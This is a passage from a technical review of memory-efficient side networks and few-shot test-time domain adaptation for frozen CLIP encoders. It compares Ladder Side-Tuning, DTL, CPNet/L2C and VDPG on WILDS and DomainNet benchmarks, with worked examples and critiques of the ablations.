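| Ladder Side-Tuning | 5.5 | 84.1 | not shown | not shown |
| DTL | not tested | not tested | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| Linear classifier | not tested | not tested | 0.6 | 57.6 |

Ladder Side-Tuning and DTL both cut memory by about two-thirds compared with full fine-tuning. Ladder Side-Tuning lost about a point of accuracy, and *Low-rank Attention Side-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also describes it as less accurate than the best methods without side networks. DTL was more accurate than LoRA on the image datasets. A linear classifier, which also sends no gradients through the encoder, needs even less memory but was far less accurate here.

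DTL feeds its side network's output into the encoder's later blocks, so gradients still pass through those blocks. In DTL+, a slightly larger version, feeding the output into every block instead of only the later ones raised memory from 1.7 to 3.1 GB and accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Sung and colleagues also tested a model that passes CLIP's image features to T5, on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. Ladder Side-Tuning used 15.3 GB of memory, compared with 27.9 GB for LoRA, and had a higher average score (76.9 against 74.3). Every method kept CLIP frozen, and the side network ran beside T5, so this result is about adapting the language model rather than CLIP.

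The saved memory can be used to train a larger model. Ladder Side-Tuning on a larger T5 scored 87.1 with 12.2 GB of training memory, while LoRA on a smaller T5 scored 85.3 with 12.6 GB. However, the larger model needs more than three times as much memory at inference (2.88 GB against 0.86 GB). *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) describes a later variant, Quantized Side Tuning, that extends the method to larger models by storing numbers in four bits.

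### The cost at inference

A side network has its own nonlinear layers, so unlike LoRA's matrices, it can't be merged into the encoder's weights and must run for every image.

Sung and colleagues argue that the delay can be small because a side layer can run in parallel with the encoder layer at the same level, but Fu and colleagues measured a substantial delay. The table gives images per second for ViT-B/16 on one graphics card.

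| Method | One image at a time | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned encoder, nothing added | 161 | 952 |
| DTL | 131 | 892 |
| Ladder Side-Tuning | 71 | 729 |

An encoder with merged LoRA or averaged weights should run at the speed in the first row. Ladder Side-Tuning ran at less than half that speed on single images and was 23% slower in batches of 16. DTL was 19% slower on single images and 6% slower in batches.

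DTL leaves the encoder's first six blocks unchanged, so when one image needs several predictions, the tasks can share those blocks' output. When Fu and colleagues ran 19 tasks on the same image, sharing the blocks took about 45% less time than running 19 separate LoRA models. With a side network that leaves the whole encoder unchanged, tasks could share the output of all 12 blocks.

Another option is to remove the side network after training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation*, first train the encoder and the side network to imitate each other. Removing the side network then cut inference time by more than a fifth. But training also changes the encoder's normalisation layers, so the encoder is no longer fully frozen and may not keep its original features.

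### CPNet beside CLIP

Chi and colleagues attach their side network, CPNet, to CLIP's image encoder and combine the two only at the end, as in Side-Tuning. CPNet is part of a larger method that also adjusts the text vectors and uses a few unlabelled images to adapt to each new domain.

CPNet receives the same input as CLIP's transformer, which is one vector per image patch (a patch embedding) and an extra token for the summary vector. It processes this input with one to six transformer blocks of the same design and width as CLIP's. Like CLIP, it produces one vector per token, with 768 entries for ViT-B/16.

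Chi and colleagues present this as a method for black-box encoders, whose internals the user can't access. CPNet doesn't read or change CLIP's intermediate layers, but it needs CLIP's output for every patch, so a service that returns only one vector per image would not be enough.

The simplest way to combine the two is to add CPNet's vectors to CLIP's. The full method first applies what Chi and colleagues call revert attention:

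A = 1 − softmax(CP(x)·I(x))

Ĩ(x) = I(x) + A·CP(x)

I(x) is a table of CLIP's output vectors and CP(x) is a table of CPNet's, each with one row per token. The product CP(x)·I(x) contains the dot product of every CPNet vector with every CLIP vector. Softmax turns each row of these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the most similar CLIP vectors. Subtracting each weight from 1 reverses the order, so the most similar CLIP vectors get the smallest weights.

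Chi and colleagues use revert attention to make CPNet learn only information that CLIP lacks. The idea comes from *Reverse Attention for Salient Object Detection* (2018), which describes a network that outlines the main objects in a picture. The network erases the regions it has already found so that its other layers detect the missing parts.

### Revert attention on two tokens

Suppose a wildlife photo has only two tokens, one for an animal's head and one for its flank. Each token's vector has two features, body shape and coat pattern. CLIP detects only shape, while CPNet repeats the shape information at the head and adds the coat pattern at the flank.

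| Token | CLIP's vector | CPNet's vector | Plain sum | Row of A | Sum with revert attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 | (2.27, 0.73) |
| Flank | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | (1.50, 0.50) |

For the head, the dot products of CPNet's vector with CLIP's two vectors are 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27, and subtracting each from 1 gives 0.27 and 0.73. The head token therefore receives 0.27 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) = (0.27, 0.73). The repeated shape falls from 1 to 0.27, and most of the addition is now coat pattern from the flank.

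For the flank, both dot products are zero because CLIP has no feature for coat pattern. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so each token gets 0.5. Revert attention therefore halves the coat pattern in the flank token, even though CLIP lacks this information. Across both tokens, the pattern added rises from 1 to 1.23 and the shape added falls from 1 to 0.77. This shift is in the intended direction, but it is far from cleanly separating old and new information.

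### Measured gains

The ablations used ViT-B/16 and added one part of the method at a time. The table gives accuracy on DomainNet's infographics after training on the other five domains, macro F1 on new cameras for iWildCam, and accuracy in the worst region for FMoW.

| Version | Infographics (%) | iWildCam (macro F1) | FMoW, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 48.2 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
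| CPNet, plain sum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 28.3 |
| CPNet, plain sum, adjusted text vectors | 51.0 | 26.9 | 33.3 |
| The same with revert attention | 51.5 | 32.9 | 36.1 |

Adding CPNet more than doubled macro F1 on iWildCam and nearly doubled worst-region accuracy on FMoW. The gain on infographics was only 1.4 points, which fits the idea that a side network helps most where CLIP's own features are weak.

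However, zero-shot CLIP is an easy baseline to beat on these two datasets. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier on frozen ViT-B/16 features scored 24.7 on iWildCam's new cameras, slightly above CPNet with the plain sum. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies differ in their training settings and zero-shot scores, and CPNet here kept CLIP's text vectors as its classifier. Still, much of the first gain may come from training on labelled camera photos rather than from processing the image separately. Training an equally large network on CLIP's output instead of the patch embeddings would separate the two effects, but the ablations don't include this test.

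The last two rows are a fairer test of revert attention, because they differ in nothing else. Revert attention raised macro F1 by 6.0 points on iWildCam but ordinary accuracy by only 2.4, from 69.1% to 71.5%, so rare species probably gained more than common ones. On FMoW, it added 2.8 points in the worst region and 1.5 on average. The half-point gain on infographics is too small to say much about.

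CPNet with revert attention scores 32.9 on iWildCam, still below the 36.4 that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning of the same encoder. On this task, adding a side network to frozen CLIP does not clearly beat fine-tuning CLIP.

### How many blocks the side network needs

Even one transformer block gave a large gain over zero-shot CLIP. Adding more blocks changed accuracy little on DomainNet but was necessary for reasonable accuracy on FMoW. Chi and colleagues used three blocks for DomainNet and iWildCam, six for FMoW, and one each for Camelyon17 and PovertyMap. The table lists the computational resources the complete method uses with batches of 64 images.

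| Blocks in CPNet | Trained parameters (millions) | Training memory (GB) | Inference memory (GB) | Inference time per batch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.2 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.73 |

Each CPNet block adds about 7 million parameters, as many as a block in CLIP's encoder. With six blocks, CPNet is half as deep as the 12-block encoder, and the method trains more than half as many parameters as full fine-tuning of the image encoder would. Going from one block to six doubles training memory but adds only 14% to inference time. CPNet uses part of the training memory to compare tokens across the whole batch and learn about the domain. Chi and colleagues don't report the same measurements for LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the figures don't show whether CPNet uses less memory than either.

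CPNet's developers expect it to need more blocks when a dataset is further from CLIP's pretraining data. The numbers of blocks they used fit this only partly. Zero-shot CLIP scores 50.1% on Camelyon17's tissue slides, which is no better than guessing between two classes, yet one block was enough there. FMoW, which has 62 classes, needed six. The difficulty of the task probably matters at least as much as the dataset's distance from the pretraining data.

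### Does CPNet learn only what CLIP lacks?

Revert attention improves accuracy in the ablation. Chi and colleagues conclude that it makes CPNet learn information distinct from CLIP's, but they don't measure the overlap between the two networks' features with or without it.

The formula itself gives a reason for doubt. If the 1 in the definition of A stands for a matrix of ones, as the dimensions require, then

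A·CP(x) = (sum of all CPNet's vectors) − softmax(CP(x)·I(x))·CP(x)

The first term is the same for every token. The second is an ordinary attention average of CPNet's vectors. In the two-token example, the sum is (1, 1) and the average for the head is (0.73, 0.27), so subtracting the average from the sum again gives (0.27, 0.73).

With two tokens, the subtraction removes half of the total weight. But a standard ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens and one summary token, so each row of A adds up to 196 out of a possible 197. If attention is spread evenly, every weight is about 0.995. If it all falls on one token, the other 196 keep their full weight. Unless CPNet's vectors largely cancel each other out, most of what revert attention adds is the sum of those vectors over the whole image, whether or not CLIP already has that information.

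In the plain sum, each token receives only its own CPNet vector. Revert attention also gives the summary token direct access to every patch, and it can make CPNet's contribution much larger. Either change could improve accuracy without making the information new to CLIP. Replacing A with a matrix of ones or with ordinary attention would test this, but the ablations include neither.

Even without revert attention, training somewhat encourages CPNet to complement CLIP, because it reduces the error of their combined prediction. The gradient is small where CLIP is already confidently right and larger where it is wrong, so CPNet learns mostly from CLIP's mistakes. However, this doesn't prevent CPNet from repeating features that CLIP already has.

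A direct test would be to use a linear model to predict CPNet's output from CLIP's on new images. Revert attention, if it works as intended, should make these predictions less accurate than the plain sum does.

### Overfitting beside a frozen encoder

Freezing CLIP keeps I(x) the same, but the classifier uses I(x) + A·CP(x). CPNet learns from the source domains, so its output isn't guaranteed to be useful, or even small, on images from a new domain.

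The report's first example, with class vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) for lemon and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for banana, shows how a side network can go wrong. Suppose a side network trained on photographs adds (0, 0.1, 0.1) to the vector of every lemon image.

| Image of a lemon | CLIP's vector | Lemon and banana scores, CLIP alone | Lemon and banana scores with the side network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96, 0.64 | 1.02, 0.78 |
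| Sketch | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.91 |

The photo keeps its correct label, so accuracy on photographs would not reveal a problem. The sketch had a much narrower margin, so the same addition changes its predicted label to banana, even though CLIP's features are intact in both cases.

CPNet showed no such loss when measured. Even with the plain sum, it did slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on infographics, a domain absent from its training data. But it had trained on five other domains, from photographs to sketches, and a side network that relied on the style of one would have done badly on the other four. Chi and colleagues don't report training on a single domain, where overfitting is more likely. Nam and colleagues found that linear probes on frozen CLIP do lose accuracy when trained only on DomainNet's photographs.

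The evidence for DTL is also mixed. Trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, it scored 35.4% on ImageNet Sketch, compared with 20.0% for LoRA. It also led LoRA by 7.5 points on ImageNet, so part of its lead on Sketch may reflect a better classifier. The encoder in that test had no zero-shot accuracy to preserve. When Chi and colleagues applied DTL to CLIP ViT-B/16 on DomainNet, it averaged 57.6%, compared with 57.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 58.8% for CoOp.

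Fu and colleagues suspect that larger side networks overfit on unfamiliar tasks. Letting DTL+ adjust every block, not just the later ones, raised accuracy by about a point on ordinary photographs but lowered it by half a point on computer-generated scenes, which are further from the pretraining data. The drop is small, and the models were trained and tested on the same datasets, so it is only weak evidence about new domains.

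Unlike full fine-tuning, a side network can be switched off to restore zero-shot CLIP exactly, provided that the text vectors also return to their original values. One could also multiply CPNet's output by a number between 0 and 1 before adding it, much as CLIP-Adapter's residual ratio limits its adapter. In the lemon example, multiplying by a half gives the sketch scores of 0.83 for lemon and 0.84 for banana, so the label is still wrong. Multiplying by a quarter gives 0.81 and 0.80, which restores the right label. Choosing that number without labelled images from the new domain would be as hard as choosing α for weight averaging.

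## Adapting to a new domain from a few unlabelled images

CPNet is trained on the source domains and then stays fixed, so every new wildlife camera gets the same side network. Few-shot test-time domain adaptation also uses a few unlabelled pictures from the new camera, which show its lighting, background and angle.

The model trains on labelled images from several source domains. It then adapts once to each new domain using a small batch of that domain's unlabelled images, usually 16, and classifies the rest. The source data are not available after training, and each new domain has the same classes as the source domains. In iWildCam, 48 test cameras supply 42,791 images, so 16 images are about 2% of an average camera's total.

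The report's first example shows why unlabelled images can help. Turning a photo of a lemon into a sketch moved its vector from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.28, 0.96, 0), a shift of (−0.32, 0.16, 0). If every sketch shifts this way, the average vector of a batch of sketches differs from the average of the training photos by exactly that shift, provided both contain the same mix of objects. Subtracting the shift from the lemon sketch's vector raises its lemon score from 0.80 to 0.96 and lowers its banana score from 0.77 to 0.64. But if the batch contains only bananas, the difference between the averages also includes how bananas differ from other objects, and subtracting it could make the scores worse. The methods in this section learn a more flexible correction from the source domains, but they also have difficulty separating the effect of the domain from that of the objects in a handful of pictures.

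### Updating a model for each domain

Zhong, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-DMoE*, trained a separate expert network on each source domain. When a new domain arrives, its unlabelled images pass through all the experts, and a small transformer called the aggregator combines the experts' features. A student network then takes a gradient step that brings its own features closer to the combined ones:

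θ′ = θ − α∇‖A(M(x)) − f(x; θ)‖

Here x is the batch of unlabelled images, M(x) the experts' features, A the aggregator, f(x; θ) the student's features and α the step size. The student's classifier does not change. After the update, the user can discard the experts and run only the student.

Training simulates this situation using the source domains. In each round, Zhong and colleagues pick one domain, set the features from that domain's expert to zero, and let the student adapt to some of the domain's images without labels. They then measure the adapted student's error on other, labelled images from the same domain and train the aggregator and the student to reduce it. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well rather than only to classify well.

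MABN, the method in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023), updates only the multipliers and offsets that batch-normalisation layers apply to their standardised features. An auxiliary branch provides the training signal through a self-supervised task, which needs no labels.

Both methods train the network's own weights on the source domains and need gradients again at test time. Chi and colleagues argue that such training can reduce CLIP's existing accuracy on new domains. Their own methods keep CLIP frozen and change no weights after training.

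### Generating a prompt from frozen features

*Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains* (2021) used unlabelled images to generate a prompt for CLIP. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Visual Domain Prompt Generator (VDPG), which applies the idea to the output of the frozen image encoder. Here, a domain prompt is a set of vectors computed from a few unlabelled images of a domain and used to adjust features for that domain.

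VDPG stores what it learns about the source domains in a knowledge bank B, a table of trained vectors. It has 100 of them for iWildCam and five for DomainNet. For a batch of images x with CLIP features E(x), the generator computes

P = softmax(QKᵀ/√h)·V, with Q = B·W_Q, K = E(x)·W_K, V = E(x)·W_V

where the W matrices are trained and h is the length of the vectors in Q and K. This is cross-attention: each bank vector collects a weighted average of the image features, with the largest weights on those that match it best. Averaging the results over the batch gives the domain prompt P. A further trained module, the guidance module, then combines P with the features of every image in the domain and passes the result to a classifier. VDPG doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

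Two extra losses shape the prompt. The first keeps the bank's vectors different from each other. The second pulls together the prompts of images from the same domain and pushes apart those from different domains, regardless of what the images show. The second loss addresses the problem in the banana example, since a prompt that depended on the objects would vary within a domain.

The 2024 paper's ablation on iWildCam, with ViT-L/14, gives macro F1 for familiar and new cameras.

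| Version | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 47.2 | 38.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.3 | 36.4 |
| Frozen CLIP with guidance module, no domain prompt | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Complete model, ordinary training | 47.0 | 32.4 |
| Complete model, training that imitates adaptation | 54.5 | 43.6 |
| The same with both extra losses | 58.9 | 45.5 |
| The same with additional unlabelled images | 60.2 | 46.5 |

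The prompt generator lowered the score on new cameras from 39.6 to 32.4 under ordinary training. The same architecture scored 43.6 when its training imitated adaptation, as in Meta-DMoE.

To check that the prompt carries information about the domain, Chi and colleagues replaced it with zeros, which lowered the final score from 46.5 to 37.1, and with random numbers, which lowered it to 24.5. These tests are not very informative, because a network trained with meaningful prompts would probably do badly with any unfamiliar input. In a better test, they gave two cameras the prompts of other cameras. The score fell more when the borrowed prompt differed more from the right one.

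### L2C step by step

L2C (Learning to Complement) is the full method of the 2025 paper that introduced CPNet. It keeps VDPG's idea of a domain prompt but lets the side network compute it from the images themselves, and it adjusts CLIP's text vectors as well. The procedure is:

1. Before training, choose text templates using only the class names, and average their text vectors to get one vector per class. The method has no further use for the text encoder.
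2. Pick one source domain. Draw 12 of its images without labels (the support set) and 52 others with labels (the query set).
3. Run CPNet on all the support images together and combine its output with stored knowledge about the source domains to form a domain prompt.
4. Add CPNet's output to CLIP's features for each query image, then use the domain prompt to adjust both these features and the class vectors.
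5. Compute the loss on the query images, update every trained part, and return to step 2. CLIP stays frozen.
6. After training, compute a domain prompt once for each new domain, from 16 unlabelled images, and use it to classify all the domain's images.

L2C needs about as much computation as VDPG. With three CPNet blocks, it trains slightly fewer parameters and runs slightly faster, but uses about 1.5 times as much memory during training.

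### Spreading out the class vectors

For step 1, Chi and colleagues look for templates that put the class vectors far apart. They measure crowding with

L_uni = Σ exp(−2‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²)

summed over all pairs of different classes i and j, where t is a class's text vector. Close pairs dominate the sum. With the lemon, banana and bus vectors from the first example, lemon and bus contribute 0.24, lemon and banana 0.12, and banana and bus 0.08.

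The method ranks the templates by this sum and starts with the lowest. It then tries the others in order, keeping a template only if averaging it in lowers the sum further. From 80 templates written for ImageNet, it kept six for DomainNet, including "a blurry photo of a" followed by the class name. From 14 templates for satellite images, it kept only the bare class name and one that describes an aerial photo "in oceania", which is not a sensible choice for every FMoW image. The criterion measures only the distances between class vectors, so a template can score well even if it matches the images badly.

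It still worked slightly better than averaging all the templates. With ViT-B/16, average accuracy on DomainNet rose from 60.9% to 61.2%, macro F1 on iWildCam from 33.6 to 35.2, and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 40.1% to 40.9%.

During training, L2C also refines the table of class vectors T:

T̃ = M_c·T·M_d + T

M_c mixes the vectors of different classes, and M_d mixes the entries within the vectors. Adding T keeps the original vectors in the result, much as CLIP-Adapter's residual path does. The training loss includes L_uni with a weight of 0.1, but in the ablation this term changed the scores on iWildCam and FMoW by at most 0.3 points.

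### Computing and applying the domain prompt

VDPG processes each unlabelled image separately and averages the results. L2C instead joins the patch embeddings of all the images into one sequence (3,136 entries for 16 images with ViT-B/16) and puts a trained vector, the domain token, in front. Attention inside CPNet combines information from every patch of every image into the token, whose output, D, summarizes the batch.

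L2C then compares D with a cache of five or ten trained key vectors, the rows of K, each paired with a value vector in V. The domain prompt is

DP = [softmax(K·Dᵀ)·V, D]

The softmax weights each value by how well its key matches D. The prompt has one row for each cache entry plus one for D, so the weights must scale the stored values separately rather than merge them into a single vector.

The prompt adjusts the features through two passes of cross-attention. In the first pass, the prompt's vectors collect information from the class vectors and, separately, from the image's features. The second pass updates the image's features with what the prompt collected from the text, and the class vectors with what it collected from the image. L2C then predicts the class whose updated vector has the highest cosine similarity to the updated image features. The updated class vectors therefore depend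 on both the domain and the individual image.

The table shows what the parts of the prompt contribute with ViT-B/16.

| Domain prompt | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | FMoW, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain token D only | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Weighted cache only | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Both | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| Both, with information averaged over separate images | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| Both, with only one cache entry | 32.8 | 33.2 |

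The cache contributes more than the token, but the token is also needed to choose the cache's weights. When the cache has only one entry, that entry's softmax weight is always 1, so the cache supplies the same vector for every domain. The drop to 33.2% on FMoW suggests that matching new domains to stored ones matters there. Processing the images together rather than one by one helped much more on FMoW than on iWildCam.

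### Training that imitates adaptation

Each pass through steps 2 to 5 is an episode. The support set stands in for the 16 images from a new domain, and the query set for the images the model must classify afterwards. A prompt that fits only the 12 support images leads to errors on the query images, so training favours prompts that describe the whole domain.

On FMoW, this form of training raised worst-region accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9% and average accuracy from 52.8% to 54.8%, with the architecture unchanged. On iWildCam, macro F1 rose from 32.8 to 35.2, and accuracy on DomainNet's infographics rose from 51.5% to 52.1%. Under ordinary training, adding the domain prompt and the cross-attention had not improved results on any of the three datasets. VDPG's generator had likewise needed episodes to be useful.

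A likely reason is that ordinary training draws each batch from many domains, and a prompt computed from such a batch can't describe any one of them. Episodes also use different images to produce the prompt and to test it. The ablation changes both at once. Training on single-domain batches without a separate support set would show which matters more.

### Wildlife cameras, satellites and tissue slides

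The next table compares the methods on WILDS. The Meta-DMoE and MABN results come from convolutional networks. FLYP is the only method in the table that trains CLIP's encoders.

| Method | Network | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | FMoW, worst region (%) | FMoW, average (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-DMoE | convolutional | 34.0 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| MABN | convolutional | 38.3 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 92.4 |
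| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 50.1 |
| VDPG | ViT-B/16 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 93.2 |
| L2C | ViT-B/16 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 54.8 | 94.2 |
| FLYP | ViT-L/14 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 63.3 | not reported |
| VDPG | ViT-L/14 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 61.9 | 96.0 |
| L2C | ViT-L/14 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 61.4 | 96.1 |

L2C's lead over VDPG is larger with ViT-B/16 than with the bigger ViT-L/14, at 5.1 points versus 2.1 on iWildCam and 3.1 versus 0.3 on FMoW's worst region. VDPG works from CLIP's output, whereas L2C's CPNet processes the images themselves, so L2C can make up for more of what a weaker encoder misses. On iWildCam, L2C with ViT-B/16 still scores below MABN, which adapts a convolutional network.

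On PovertyMap, L2C with ViT-B/16 reached a correlation of 0.50 in the worse of the urban and rural groups, compared with 0.38 for VDPG. MABN reached 0.56, and L2C matched it only with ViT-L/14. CLIP accepts only three colour channels, so L2C used three of the eight channels in these satellite images.

With ViT-L/14, L2C beats FLYP by 6.7 points on iWildCam and by 0.7 on FMoW's worst region, while FLYP has the higher average accuracy on FMoW. L2C has an advantage in this comparison because it uses 16 unlabelled images from each target domain and FLYP uses none. Chi and colleagues also list a macro F1 of 46.0 on iWildCam for FLYP with weight averaging, which cuts L2C's lead there to 2.6 points. *Finetune like you pretrain* reports the same figure for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, so the comparison behind the remaining gap isn't like-for-like either.

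The L2C paper has no FLYP result for ViT-B/16, but *Finetune like you pretrain* reports that FLYP scored 35.6 on iWildCam and 41.3% on FMoW's worst region. Ordinary full fine-tuning scored 35.0 and 39.2% in the same paper. L2C scored 35.2 and 40.9%, about the same as these two methods, which train the encoder and use no data from the target domain.

L2C's ablation gives a rough idea of how much the target images help. The version without a domain prompt doesn't use these images, and it scored 33.2 on iWildCam and 36.0% on FMoW's worst region. The full method scored 2.0 and 4.9 points higher, though some of that gain may come from the episodes and the extra trained layers. Giving L2C the prompt of a different domain, as in the VDPG experiment, would isolate the effect of the target images. Neither paper reports how accuracy changes with the number of target images, or when they all show the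 same class, which could easily happen if an automatic camera records 16 pictures of one herd.

An overlapping group of researchers developed all four adaptation methods, and there do not seem to be any published replications by other groups.

### DomainNet, and a weak baseline

For DomainNet, the researchers trained on five domains and tested on the sixth, holding out each domain once. The table gives percentage accuracy with ViT-B/16. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary full fine-tuning on the pooled source domains.

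| Test domain | Zero-shot CLIP | ERM | MIRO | VDPG | L2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 69.9 | 68.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Infographics | 48.2 | 22.5 | 37.1 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| Paintings | 65.4 | 46.5 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Quick drawings | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Photographs | 82.3 | 58.7 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| Sketches | 62.5 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average | 57.1 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |

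VDPG scores 0.8 points below zero-shot CLIP on photographs, even though its encoder is frozen and it uses some of the target images. With ViT-L/14, it scores 85.0%, compared with 86.0% for zero-shot CLIP using bare class names and 87.1% using "a photo of" before each name. VDPG replaces CLIP's text-based classifier with a trained one, which can be worse in a domain that CLIP already handles well. L2C starts from the text vectors and gains 3.2 points on photographs with ViT-B/16. On quick drawings, where zero-shot CLIP is weakest, the two methods that train the encoder score highest.

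ERM's average of 44.4% makes full fine-tuning look very poor, but it may partly reflect how the model was trained. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) report the figure in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*. They trained the whole encoder and a classifier with Adam and, to save computation, did not tune the learning rate separately for CLIP. Their default rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, is higher than one that reduced accuracy under distribution shift in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. The ERM results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points on paintings.

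The same procedure gave 44.0% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so fine-tuning removed nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Cha and colleagues' method, MIRO, adds a penalty for moving the encoder's intermediate features away from their pretrained values. It recovered 9.6 points but fell short of zero-shot CLIP.

Better fine-tuning can beat zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet. Teterwak and colleagues tested many methods on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION. Average accuracy was 59.5% for zero-shot, 50.5% for ERM, 57.5% for MIRO and 63.6% for CLIPood. CLIPood trains the encoder by comparing images with the text vectors of the classes. *CLIPood* (2023) reports that this loss outperforms standard fine-tuning even without the method's special margin and moving average. CLIPood uses no images from the target domain, yet its 4.1-point gain over zero-shot accuracy equals L2C's in the other comparison. The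 match may be a coincidence because the two encoders have different pretraining data, but ERM's 44.4% in that comparison is clearly a poor estimate of what full fine-tuning can do.

A simpler adaptation method also comes close to L2C. Chi and colleagues combined CoOp's trained prompts with TPT (test-time prompt tuning), which takes gradient steps to make the model's predictions more confident. This raised CoOp's average from 58.8% to 60.6%, 0.6 points below L2C. Unlike L2C, the combination requires access to CLIP's internals.

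### How many source domains a prompt needs

A model must train on more than one domain to learn how domains differ. In the 2024 paper, Chi and colleagues tested VDPG on DomainNet's clipart domain after training it on one to five of the other domains, chosen at random.

| Source domains | Accuracy on clipart (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.9 |
| 1 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 75.7 |
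| 5 | 76.3 |

When trained on one source domain, VDPG scored 14 points below zero-shot CLIP. The encoder was frozen, so the whole loss came from the parts trained on top of it. With only one domain, the loss term that separates the prompts of different domains can't operate, and every episode comes from the same domain, so nothing in training rewards a prompt for changing with the domain. Adding a second source domain raised accuracy above zero-shot CLIP. The 2025 paper has no such test for L2C, which relies on the same kind of episodes. A hospital with labelled slides from only its own scanner would therefore do better to start with a simpler method, such as averaging a trained classifier with the text-based one.
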